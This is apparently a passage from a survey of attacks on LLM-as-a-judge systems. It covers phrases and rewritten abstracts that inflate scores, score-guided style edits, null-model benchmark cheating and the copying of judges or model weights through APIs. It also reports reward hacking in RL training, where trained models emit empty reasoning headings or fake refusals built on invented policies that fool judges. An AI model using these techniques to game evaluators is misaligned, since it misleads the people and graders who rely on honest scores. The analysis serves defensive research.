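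### Why comparison resisted better than scoring

Judges that compared two texts resisted the attack well, even on the surrogate. Adding four words to a summary raised its chance of winning on overall quality from 50% to 51.3%. The highest chance in any of the four comparison tests was 57.1%.

Raina and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. The phrase only has to raise one text's score when the judge is scoring, but when the judge is comparing two texts, the phrase has to work whatever the rival text is.

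They also considered a more mechanical reason. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results:

p = ½ × [P(A wins, with the attacked text as A) + P(B wins, with the attacked text as B)]

The same phrase therefore has to make the judge favour A in one run and B in the other. To test how much this mattered, the researchers fixed the attacked text in one position and searched again. The average rank improved from 8.5 to 6.2 at best, compared with 7.0 when they used both orders. Averaging over the two orders explains only a little of the resistance, and the researchers do not explain the rest.

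Pairwise comparison is not safe in general. JudgeDeceiver beat pairwise judges with the answers in either order, but it used the judge's own weights and made a new suffix for every question, which makes it a much stronger attack than a four-word phrase that must work on every text.

### Rewriting the abstract of a paper

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its text, and the AI reviewer still read the whole paper. They used no hidden instructions and no odd wording, such as phrases made of rare praise words.

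The attacker uses a commercial model both to rewrite the abstract and to review the paper. In each round, the model writes four new abstracts and typically reviews the paper six times with each one. The abstract with the highest average rating becomes the starting point for the next round if it scores higher than the current one. Five rounds cost about $1 and take about five minutes for a ten-page conference paper.

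The researchers tried three ways of rewriting an abstract. The "meaning-preserving" strategy rewords it without adding, removing or changing any claims. "Rewriting" composes a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and "overclaiming" presents the contribution more forcefully, perhaps more than the paper justifies.

The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI, with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini as reviewers. Each reviewer rated every paper on a 10-point scale, eight times before the attack and eight times after. An attack counted as successful if the average rating rose and a one-sided significance test gave p < 0.05. About 38% of attacks succeeded, and these raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The success rate was over 50% for papers the AI reviewer had initially rated as rejects (an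 average below 4) and under 30% for borderline papers.

An author with a single submission should expect a lower success rate and a smaller gain than those reported. The 38% counts a paper if *any* of the three strategies worked, but the author has to choose one. Even if rewriting did nothing, three tests at the 5% level could count up to 14% of papers as successes. The average gains also leave out the papers for which the attack failed. If those papers' ratings had stayed the same, the average gain over all papers would have been about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

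The 38% figure comes from tests in which the same model, with the same review prompt, guided the rewriting and judged the result. Li and colleagues also sent the abstracts to reviewers that had not been used to prepare them, including larger models from the same company, models from the other company, and the original models with different review prompts. The ASR generally fell, but the abstracts that still worked raised ratings by about as much as before. The gain varied with the reviewer, and abstracts prepared on GPT 5.4 Mini gained more from Gemini 3 Flash than from GPT 5.4 Mini itself. So the attack can work without any knowledge of the reviewing model, though generally less than 38% of the time.

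The attack did worse on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The "rewriting" strategy alone succeeded on four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT 5.4 Mini. A 5% significance test would produce one success in 20 by chance. The researchers suggest that the papers' length protected them, since the abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text.

### Whether the science stayed the same

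Li and colleagues kept the scientific content fixed mainly by changing only the abstract. For the meaning-preserving strategy, they also had the rewriting model compare each version with the original, and discarded any that it did not rate as equivalent. In the prompts for the other two strategies, they instructed the model not to invent results. They report no human checks.

They define a fair rewrite as one that expert human reviewers would rate about the same as the original, but they did not ask any experts. They therefore cannot rule out that some rewritten abstracts deserved a better rating, or that a careful reader would have marked others down for exaggeration. They have some evidence against the first possibility. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although the experiments had not changed, and the rewritten abstracts scored no better on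 a measure of fluency.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) had people check whether its attack preserved a paper's scientific content. The attack revises the presentation of a whole paper, including its introduction, discussion and account of earlier work, but may not alter data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and judged that the scientific content had survived in 20. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97.

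Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the framing changed but the science did not. That seems too generous, since a paper's main claims are part of its science. The rewritten abstracts could easily have the same problem, because an abstract consists largely of claims.

### Evidence that attacks carry over, and evidence that they don't

Yang and colleagues measured transfer among Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Papers gained 1.42 points on average when the same model guided the revision and reviewed the result. They gained 1.50 points when one Claude model guided the revision and the other reviewed it. When one of the two models was Claude and the other was GPT, the average gain was 0.57 points, about 40% of the same-model figure, and the smallest gain for any pair was 0.13. Changing the review guidelines made little difference. Papers revised for one conference's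 guidelines gained 13% of the rating scale under those guidelines and 11% to 12% under two other conferences' guidelines.

Rewriting a paper to raise its score may not require a surrogate model. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Joachim Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers rated papers higher after a language model had rewritten them once, with no search for a higher score. They also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. If so, text that scores well with one AI reviewer has a good chance of scoring well with another.

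Gradient-based attacks have transferred much less successfully. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings on AI agents rather than judges. Strings prepared on Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of roughly 22% to 36% on other Qwen models, but under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for strings designed to work across many tasks.

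*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for judges that score images. Wang and colleagues used the gradients of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to alter images in ways too faint for people to notice. Averaged over three judge prompts, the changes raised scores by 11.8 points out of 100 on that model, by 4.8 on a larger Qwen model, and by 0.3 on GPT-5. The paper describes the transfer to commercial models as robust, but the gain on GPT-5 was less than 3% of the gain on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

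Stylistic changes transfer between some judges but not others. *Turning Bias into Bugs* found that judges have different and sometimes opposite style preferences, so a change that raises the score from one judge can lower the score from another.

### Does ordinary meaning travel better?

One explanation for this disagreement is that an attack transfers well if it works through the ordinary meaning of the text, and badly if it depends on how one model handles particular tokens. Any capable judge has to understand English, so if a paper presents its use of only two datasets as a deliberate choice, every AI reviewer can follow the argument and many may accept it. A GCG string exploits one model's particular weights. Models from the same family may share enough training for the string to keep some of its effect, but a model from another company has less in common with the surrogate.

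*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence that attacks can transfer between judges through their meaning. A model trained to score well with a judge learned to pretend that the user had made extra requests, which its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, tended to treat these requests as genuine. This transfer is unsurprising because the deception is in plain English. But the answers also contained false signs that the text had ended, so meaning may not account for the whole effect.

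Several results don't fit:

- **Punctuation.** *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that answers made up only of punctuation could make GPT-4o accept up to 35% of them as correct. Similarly minimal answers fooled other companies' models too. A colon has no meaning that could persuade anyone.
- **Short strings found by search.** The strings in *AdvJudge-Zero*, many of which say nothing about the answer, also fooled a reward model with 70 billion parameters.
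- **Broken-up tokens.** In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that inserts emoji to change how the judge splits words into tokens. It acts on tokens about as directly as an attack can, yet it worked on ten judges.
- **Words of praise.** The phrases found by Raina and colleagues have an ordinary meaning, but Mistral-7B ignored them when it rated overall quality.

A broader explanation is that an attack transfers when the target shares the weakness it exploits. Besides an understanding of English, models share training data, formats and ways of splitting text. The researchers who tested punctuation suspect that some of their other minimal answers work because such answers are common in question-and-answer datasets. *Turning Bias into Bugs* found that style attacks often transfer from one judge to another but not in the opposite direction, perhaps because developers trained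 some judges on the output of others. This explanation covers the awkward cases, but it is little help in predicting transfer unless someone has already identified the shared weakness.

The studies also define success differently. A GCG string succeeds only if an agent carries out the attacker's instruction, whereas a rewritten paper only has to change a rating. Ratings can capture small effects that a yes-or-no measure misses, which would make readable attacks look more transferable even if they weren't. The target models differ too, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. A fairer test would prepare a readable text and a gradient-made string on the same surrogate, make them equally effective there, and send both to the same judges.

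The failure of GCG strings to transfer is therefore limited reassurance for the operator of an API-only judge. GCG loses most of its effectiveness without the judge's weights, but an attacker can use a different kind of attack.

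## Attacks guided only by the judge's scores

An attacker who can query the judge many times needs neither its weights nor a surrogate. They change the submission, request a new score, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. The score guides the search as a gradient would, but much less efficiently, because each query tests only one version of the text. So the attacker has to start from text that nearly works, choose from a short list of changes, or make very many queries.

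### One answer to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from text that nearly worked. They entered three benchmarks with a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same irrelevant answer. The judge was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from late 2023. The best verified results in the table date from before October 2024.

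| Benchmark | Handmade answer | After a search | Best verified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control is a statistical correction that stops long answers from winning because of their length. The null model's answer was short, so the correction helped the attacker, raising the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

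The researchers knew the official judge templates and could query the judge through its API, but they did not use the test questions. The handmade answer imitates the template's layout so that the judge treats a fake comparison as the real one. It works whether the judge sees it first or second, though for different reasons. Answers that only praised themselves, or told the judge which verdict to give, won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval.

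To improve the handmade answer, the researchers put a string of tokens in front of it and ran a random search. Each step replaces one randomly chosen token with another and tests the new string on several questions from a public dataset. The search keeps the replacement unless it increases the total loss. In the AlpacaEval experiments, the loss for each question is

−ln P(the judge picks the null model)

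Like the logit gap, this loss can show progress even when the verdict stays the same. For AlpacaEval, the search used ten questions and 384 steps, or at least 3,840 queries. The same calculation gives at least 768 queries for Arena-Hard-Auto and at least 256 for MT-Bench.

The search added about 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 16 on Arena-Hard-Auto, so most of the null model's success against GPT-4 came from knowing the template. Against two open-weight judges, most of its success came from the search. The handmade answer had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B, and a search of 8,192 steps raised both to about 95%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to mislead with a fake comparison because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4.

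Keeping the exact template secret might not have helped much. When the researchers ran the search on four reworded templates and tested the result on the official one, the win rate with Llama-3-8B was still 92.1%. However, rewording a template can leave its layout intact, and the attack imitates that layout.

### Learning which edits a judge rewards

Anyone who opened the null model's answer would see that something was wrong. BITE, the attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, starts with a good answer and changes its style. It chooses from eight edits that earlier research had linked to higher scores:

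- a more cheerful tone
- a made-up book citation
- padding that adds no new facts
- a claim that other people approve of the answer
- an irrelevant aside
- headings, bold type or similar formatting
- a layout like that of a data file
- an emoji

The attacker doesn't know which of these will raise a particular judge's score. Trying them uses up queries, but an attacker who sticks with the first one that works may miss a better one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing which slot machine to play. In a contextual bandit, the best choice can also depend on the situation, here the question and the current answer.

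BITE keeps the three best answers found so far. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick one of these answers at random.
2. Choose an edit.
3. Have a small helper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, apply it.
4. Send the new answer to the judge. The reward is the new score minus the score of the answer before the edit.
5. Update the estimate for that edit, add the new answer to the collection, and drop the worst if there are now more than three.

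After 25 rounds, the attacker uses the answer with the highest score. A rule called LinUCB makes the choice in step 2:

b_t = the edit b with the largest value of x_t·θ_b + α√(x_tᵀ A_b⁻¹ x_t)

Here x_t is a list of numbers that represents the question and the current answer. The first term estimates the reward from edit b, using the learned weights θ_b. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. A_b records the situations in which the algorithm has already tried the edit, so the bonus shrinks with each trial.

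The following trace is invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, it has three edits, replaces x_t with the number 1, and sets α to 1. If an edit has had n trials, its value is then

(sum of its rewards) ÷ (1 + n) + 1 ÷ √(1 + n)

| Round | Value of padding | Value of formatting | Value of emoji | Edit chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | padding | 6 → 7 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | padding | 7 → 7 |
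| 3 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | formatting | 7 → 8 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.00 | formatting | 8 → 7 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.00 | emoji | 8 → 8 |

Padding earns a point in round 1, so the algorithm tries it again. The second attempt earns nothing, and the value of padding drops below that of the untried edits. The algorithm then tries formatting, which also earns a point the first time and nothing the second. The attacker ends up with an answer that scored 8, two points more than the original.

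BITE raised scores by an average of 1.36 points on o3-mini and 1.73 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both proprietary judges, and by 1.35 on Llama-3.3-70B, 1.91 on DeepSeek-R1 and 2.01 on Qwen3-235B, which are open-weight. The BITE paper summarizes the gains as 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. The gains were larger on pointwise judging alone, where the average score rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval questions and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard. The overall averages may be lower because they include pairwise tests, which use narrower scales.

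An attack counts as successful if it raises the score by at least one point or, in pairwise judging, changes the verdict in the attacker's favour. The attack success rate was 65% to 79% for pairwise judging and mostly around 95% for pointwise judging.

In a test of automated paper review, the average score rose from 5.28 to 7.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 7.43 to 7.67 with o3-mini. The study's appendix describes the edited text as a review of a paper, not the paper itself, so it is unclear how these results apply to authors.

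The bandit contributes little. Choosing the edits at random instead of with LinUCB, with everything else unchanged, lowered the ASR on AlpacaEval's factual questions from 96.0% to 94.8% for pointwise judging and from 69.5% to 64.7% for pairwise judging. This makes sense, since 25 rounds divided among eight edits leave about three trials of each for the bandit to learn from. Most of the attack's strength comes from having a varied set of edits and keeping the best result.

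### Scores against gradients

The researchers also compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, the gradient attack on pairwise judges, using three smaller open-weight judges. After 25 queries, BITE's average gain was 1.48 on Llama-3-8B, 1.91 on Qwen3-8B and 2.00 on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. JudgeDeceiver's average gains on the same judges after 600 steps were 1.00, 2.00 and zero, respectively. The researchers conclude that BITE outperforms JudgeDeceiver, although JudgeDeceiver was slightly ahead on Qwen3-8B.

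JudgeDeceiver failed on the third judge because its search is designed to control the first words of the reply, and that model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Access to the weights gave JudgeDeceiver no advantage here because its method used them poorly. BITE uses only the final score, so the judge's reasoning doesn't interfere with the attack.

### Better answers, biased judges or luck

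A judge may be right to give a better-presented answer a higher score, since readers prefer clear writing and many rubrics reward it. This reasoning is hard to apply to some of BITE's edits, such as inventing a citation or claiming that earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. These two edits also change the answer's meaning, though the paper describes all eight edits as preserving it. When GPT-5 rated how well each edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, the invented citation had the lowest rating, 0.72. It is harder to decide whether formatting deserves a higher score, since it can make an answer easier to use.

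Luck is another possible explanation. BITE scores up to 25 new versions of an answer and reports the best result. Suppose that the edits did nothing, and that each new scoring had a probability q of coming out higher than the first by chance. The probability of at least one apparent success would be

1 − (1 − q)^25

This is 65% if q is 4.1%, and 99.6% if q is 20%. The ASR could therefore be high even if style had no effect. q is unknown because the paper does not report how often its judges changed the score of an unchanged answer. A real attacker who gets a lucky score may not get it again when the judge scores the final submission.

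The paper's other experiments help separate these explanations. In one, a language model rewrites the answer once to make it clearer and more helpful without changing its meaning. In another, called Iterative Rewrite, the model repeats this for 25 rounds and keeps a collection of the best answers, as BITE does. The table gives the ASR on factual questions.

| Benchmark and format | One rewrite | Iterative Rewrite | BITE |
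|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 64.1% | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 32.7% | 49.5% | 69.5% |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 70.2% | 86.5% | 95.8% |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 54.0% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

Luck can't explain all of this. If scores only varied at random, a single rewrite should raise the score no more than half the time, but in pointwise judging it did so 64% and 70% of the time. Iterative Rewrite has as many chances as BITE to benefit from random variation, and it also benefits from any real improvement in the writing, but BITE's ASR was still 7 to 20 percentage points higher. That difference is probably the best estimate of what the eight edits add beyond luck and clearer writing, and it is much smaller than the headline ASR.

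There is also some evidence that the substance of the answers did not improve. The researchers had a model strip the stylistic features from both the original and the attacked answers. The attacked answers then scored 6.67 on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.29 for the originals, and 5.51 on Arena-Hard, compared with 5.45. Almost none of the gain of more than two points remained. However, this test can't distinguish bias from luck, since a lucky score would also disappear when the judge scored a new version. Having the judge rescore each winning answer several times, unchanged, would have been a simple way to tell the two apart.

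### Training as a search with many queries

A model trained by reinforcement learning with an LLM judge can carry out the same kind of search with a vastly larger budget. The basic training method, REINFORCE, estimates how to change the model from

average of (r − r̄) × gradient of ln π(y)

where r is the judge's score for answer y, r̄ is the average score, and π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The only gradient in this formula belongs to the model being trained. The judge contributes a number, so the method works just as well with an API-only judge as with an open-weight one.

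GRPO, the related method used in many of these experiments, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of answers. Suppose seven answers in a group score 6 and one scores 9. The answer that scored 9 gets a weight of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If the 9 came from a flaw in the judge, this large weight can make the trick spread even if it appears only once in thousands of answers.

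### A model that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a training run that went wrong. The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four answers to each, so the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, issued up to 120,000 verdicts. It received the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word heading, a kind that normally introduces a chain of reasoning, with no reasoning or answer after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the model's responses as correct.

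To test whether other judges had the same weakness, the researchers tried ten minimal responses on five question datasets. Some responses were blank or contained only punctuation, and others were short phrases that introduce a solution. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table shows each judge's average false positive rate across all responses and datasets, and its highest rate for any single combination of response and dataset.

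| Judge | Access | Average FPR | Worst FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | open-weight | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open-weight | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | API-only | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | open-weight | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | API-only | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | open-weight, specialised | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | API-only | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | open-weight, specialised | 1.1% | 11.5% |

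On average, the API-only judges did much better than the two largest open-weight models, but a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as GPT-4o. Results also varied widely between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the correct answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, but to none of the questions in a dataset covering many subjects.

Qwen2.5-72B unexpectedly did much worse than its smaller relative. The researchers suspect that large models tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response they were supposed to judge. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR fell from 87.6% to zero on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which fits the explanation. On a set of more open-ended questions, though, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge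 often needs the question to assess such answers at all.

### What Master-RM adds

To address this, the researchers trained judges to reject responses with no real content. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences "No" and added them to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. None of the ten test responses was in the new examples. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. The 7B model had an average FPR of 0.1% and a worst FPR of 2.9%, while the 32B model had an average of 0.8% and a worst of 5.4%.

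The 20,000 new examples account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-RLVR, the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 examples, already had an average FPR of 1.1%, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning. The new examples mainly lowered the worst-case FPR, from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little harm to ordinary judging. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that use reference answers, Master-RM-7B was right 94.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-RLVR 95.0%. On the harder version, Master-RM-7B scored 84.4% and Qwen2.5-RLVR 82.5%.

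The study does not include a training run with Master-RM as the judge, so it does not show whether a model in training would find another way to fool the judge. The training runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* suggest that one might. General-Verifier had resisted nearly all the strings in that study's tests, but it still rewarded many wrong answers in training.

Asking judges to reason before answering did not reliably fix the problem either. When the researchers had judges explain their reasoning and took the majority verdict of five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. These models had not been specifically trained to reason about verdicts.

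### Deceiving judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested judges that did have such training. Its tasks, such as writing an essay, have no correct answer. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

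The researchers then used each small judge to train three chat models for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run required at least 1.2 million scored answers. The reward was a fractional score computed from the judge's probabilities, like the one Raina and colleagues used, so even small improvements raised the reward.

With the judges that didn't reason, the chat models' rewards climbed towards the maximum, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Based on these scores alone, the reasoning judges seem to have succeeded.

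The answers themselves were very poor. In the study's main example, a user asks for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refuses, claiming that a platform policy forbids it to write essays. It then marks its response as finished, adds a note approving of the refusal, and invents a policy banning exactly what the user requested. The gpt-oss-120b judge treats the invented policy as real and gives the refusal 9 out of 9.

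The same model did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, compares each answer with one from a reference model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, both far more capable models. On difficult questions about subjects such as programming and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%. The other two chat models did worse than the Llama model. A Llama model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult questions, though its training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

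The researchers read 100 of the outputs by hand, found the same strategy throughout, and concluded that the outputs deceived the judges. They also read the judges' explanations. In the essay example, gpt-oss-120b cited the invented policy in its reasoning and found nothing adversarial in the response, even though its prompt included instructions to look for such manipulation and give it a very low score. GPT-4.1's explanations showed that it mistook made-up requests for the user's own.

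This is convincing evidence that deception occurred, because refusing to write a harmless essay is clearly a poor response, even without human ratings to confirm it. The evidence is weaker on how much of the 89.6% came from deception, because a judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict, and the study reports no human ratings of the Arena-Hard answers. The researchers could have measured the effect of the added text by removing everything after the false ending, asking GPT-4.1 to judge the answers again, and checking how far the score dropped.

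The attack on gpt-oss-120b depended on training the small judges on its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges only to match its scores, the chat models learned tricks that fooled the small judges but not gpt-oss-120b. Yet the judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well either way, scoring 85.1 without its reasoning and 85.9 with it, where 100 is perfect agreement. A judge that had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b evidently shared more of its weaknesses, but this difference was barely visible in the agreement scores.

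## Copying a proprietary judge through its API

Each query in a score-guided attack costs money and leaves a record with the provider. An attacker could instead send the judge a few hundred queries and train another model to reproduce its outputs, which is called model extraction. The attacker could then prepare attacks on the copy in private. Companies also have a commercial reason to copy a judge, since a good one is expensive to build.

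A judge is easier to copy than a general chatbot because it may return only a whole number from 1 to 10, while a chatbot can answer a question in many acceptable ways. An attacker can use that number directly as a training label, and it costs almost nothing to generate. Material to grade is also easy to find, since the attacker can submit any question with any model's answer to it.

There is already some demand for copying judges this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some of them, Claude graded answers against a rubric so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The accusation comes from a competitor. Using a judge's grades as rewards is also not quite the same as training a copy of the judge, but both start with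 collecting grades in bulk.

### Turning scores into comparisons and rankings

*JudgeStealer* copies a judge's scoring, pairwise comparison and ranking while querying it only for pointwise scores. Suppose three answers to one question score 8, 5 and 5. These scores show that the first answer beats each of the others and that the other two tie, which also gives the ranking. Three queries therefore produce seven training examples: three scores, three comparisons and one ranking. Comparisons can't be converted back into scores, because knowing that one answer beat another doesn't reveal either score.

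The conversion relies on the judge being consistent across formats, so the researchers compared converted verdicts with direct ones. On average, pointwise verdicts agreed with pairwise ones 88.7% of the time and with listwise ones 88.7%. Pairwise and listwise verdicts agreed 95.0% of the time. Large Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones, so the judges most worth copying are easier to copy this way.

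### Choosing the queries

The method starts with 80 random questions, each with three answers, and trains a first version of the copy on the judge's scores. In each later round it samples 100 more questions, sends the judge the 20 with the highest value of

Γ = D + 0.25 × U + B

and trains the copy again. The three terms are:

- **D, diversity.** This is the distance in meaning between the question with its answers and the nearest set already used. The method excludes extreme outliers.
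- **U, uncertainty.** This measures how widely the copy spreads its probability over the possible scores. It is 0 if the copy is certain of one score and 1 if it considers all ten equally likely.
- **B, bias.** This is high if neutral padding raises the copy's scores, or if the copy's verdict on two answers depends on their order.

When the judge gives a 7, the training also gives the copy a little credit for predicting 6 or 8. After the last round, the copy trains on the comparisons, then on the rankings, and finally on all three kinds of data together.

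Choosing the questions carefully added little. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and questions from the public GPT4All dataset, choosing at random lowered pairwise agreement from 78.3% to 74.0% and left listwise agreement almost unchanged. Removing the final round of mixed training had a larger effect, lowering the share of scores that the copy matched exactly from 36.1% to 24.0%.

*JudgeStealer* treats about 300 queries as a low budget and about 2,000 as a normal one. At the smallest budget tested, 0.5% of the available questions, the copy of GPT-5.4 came within one point of the original's score about half the time and agreed with over 70% of its pairwise verdicts. The main figures for GPT-5.4 probably required no more than 600 queries, because they match the results of a comparison in the study that lists that budget. With 600 queries, the whole process took 66 minutes.

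### What the accuracies measure

The table shows how often a small copy based on Qwen3-1.7B agreed with each judge on GPT4All questions. Figures in brackets are for a baseline that picks questions at random and queries the judge in all three formats.

| Judge copied | Access | Score within one point | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | API-only | 61.0% (38.4%) | 78.3% (42.3%) | 63.5% (62.8%) |
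| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API-only | 67.0% (57.7%) | 81.3% (77.2%) | 60.3% (64.7%) |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 64.0% (57.3%) | 85.8% (79.4%) | 71.0% (70.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 73.3% (56.0%) | 87.0% (82.9%) | 71.6% (70.0%) |

The study's headline accuracies, in the last row, come from an open-weight judge, which an attacker could simply download. The copies of the two API-only judges were less accurate.

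"Accuracy" here means agreement with the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes, which suits an attacker who wants to predict the judge. But the 73.3% figure counts any score within one point of the judge's on a 10-point scale as agreement. The copy gave exactly the same score 54.0% of the time.

The baseline comes close to *JudgeStealer* in several settings and beats it on Claude's rankings, but it falls far behind on pairwise judging with GPT-5.4, where it reached only 42.3%. Most of that gap must come from score conversion and the training procedure, because the version of *JudgeStealer* that chose its questions at random still reached 74.0%.

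A more important baseline, the same small model before it saw any of the judge's verdicts, is missing. The answers came from 25 models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many comparisons were probably easy enough that two competent judges would agree without either having copied the other. It is therefore unclear how much of the 87.0% comes from what the copy learned from DeepSeek's model.

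An attacker with more resources can copy the judge more accurately. Copies with 32 billion parameters agreed with 86% to 91% of GPT-5.4's pairwise verdicts and 78% to 80% of its rankings. When the researchers collected GPT-5.4's written explanations along with its scores, the small copy's agreement rose to 88.6% on pairwise verdicts and 74.8% on rankings. Some of this gain may come from the copy's own reasoning before it answers, since another model wrote the explanations for the converted comparisons and rankings.

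In all these tests, the researchers wrote the judge's prompt themselves and gave the copy the same one. They did not try to copy a judge with a private rubric, the case where extraction would be most useful. If the prompt is public, an attacker can already recreate the judge by paying for the same model, and a copy adds only access to its own weights, privacy and unlimited queries.

### What richer interfaces have leaked

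*JudgeStealer* imitates a judge's behaviour without recovering any of its parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights from OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They exploited the last step of a language model, which multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g(p), by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

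z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. One of Meta's early LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096. The first 4,096 lists of logits from such a model can be independent of one another, but every later list is then a weighted sum of those. An attacker can therefore learn h by collecting lists until new ones are weighted sums of the earlier ones. A standard decomposition of the lists then gives W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

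No commercial API returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's did return log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias b to four unlikely tokens lifts them into the top five, next to t, the token that was originally the most likely. For each lifted token i,

z_i − z_t = ln P(i) − ln P(t) − b

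By repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, the attacker recovers the whole list, apart from a constant.

The attack extracted the last layer of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finding the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities is only a partial fix, because a slower version of the attack needs only the logit bias.

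The stolen layer is of little use against a judge. For a yes/no judge, the logit gap is

F = (w_No − w_Yes) · g(p)

where w_No and w_Yes are two rows of W. The attacker now has those rows, but g(p) depends on all the earlier layers, which are still secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the others.

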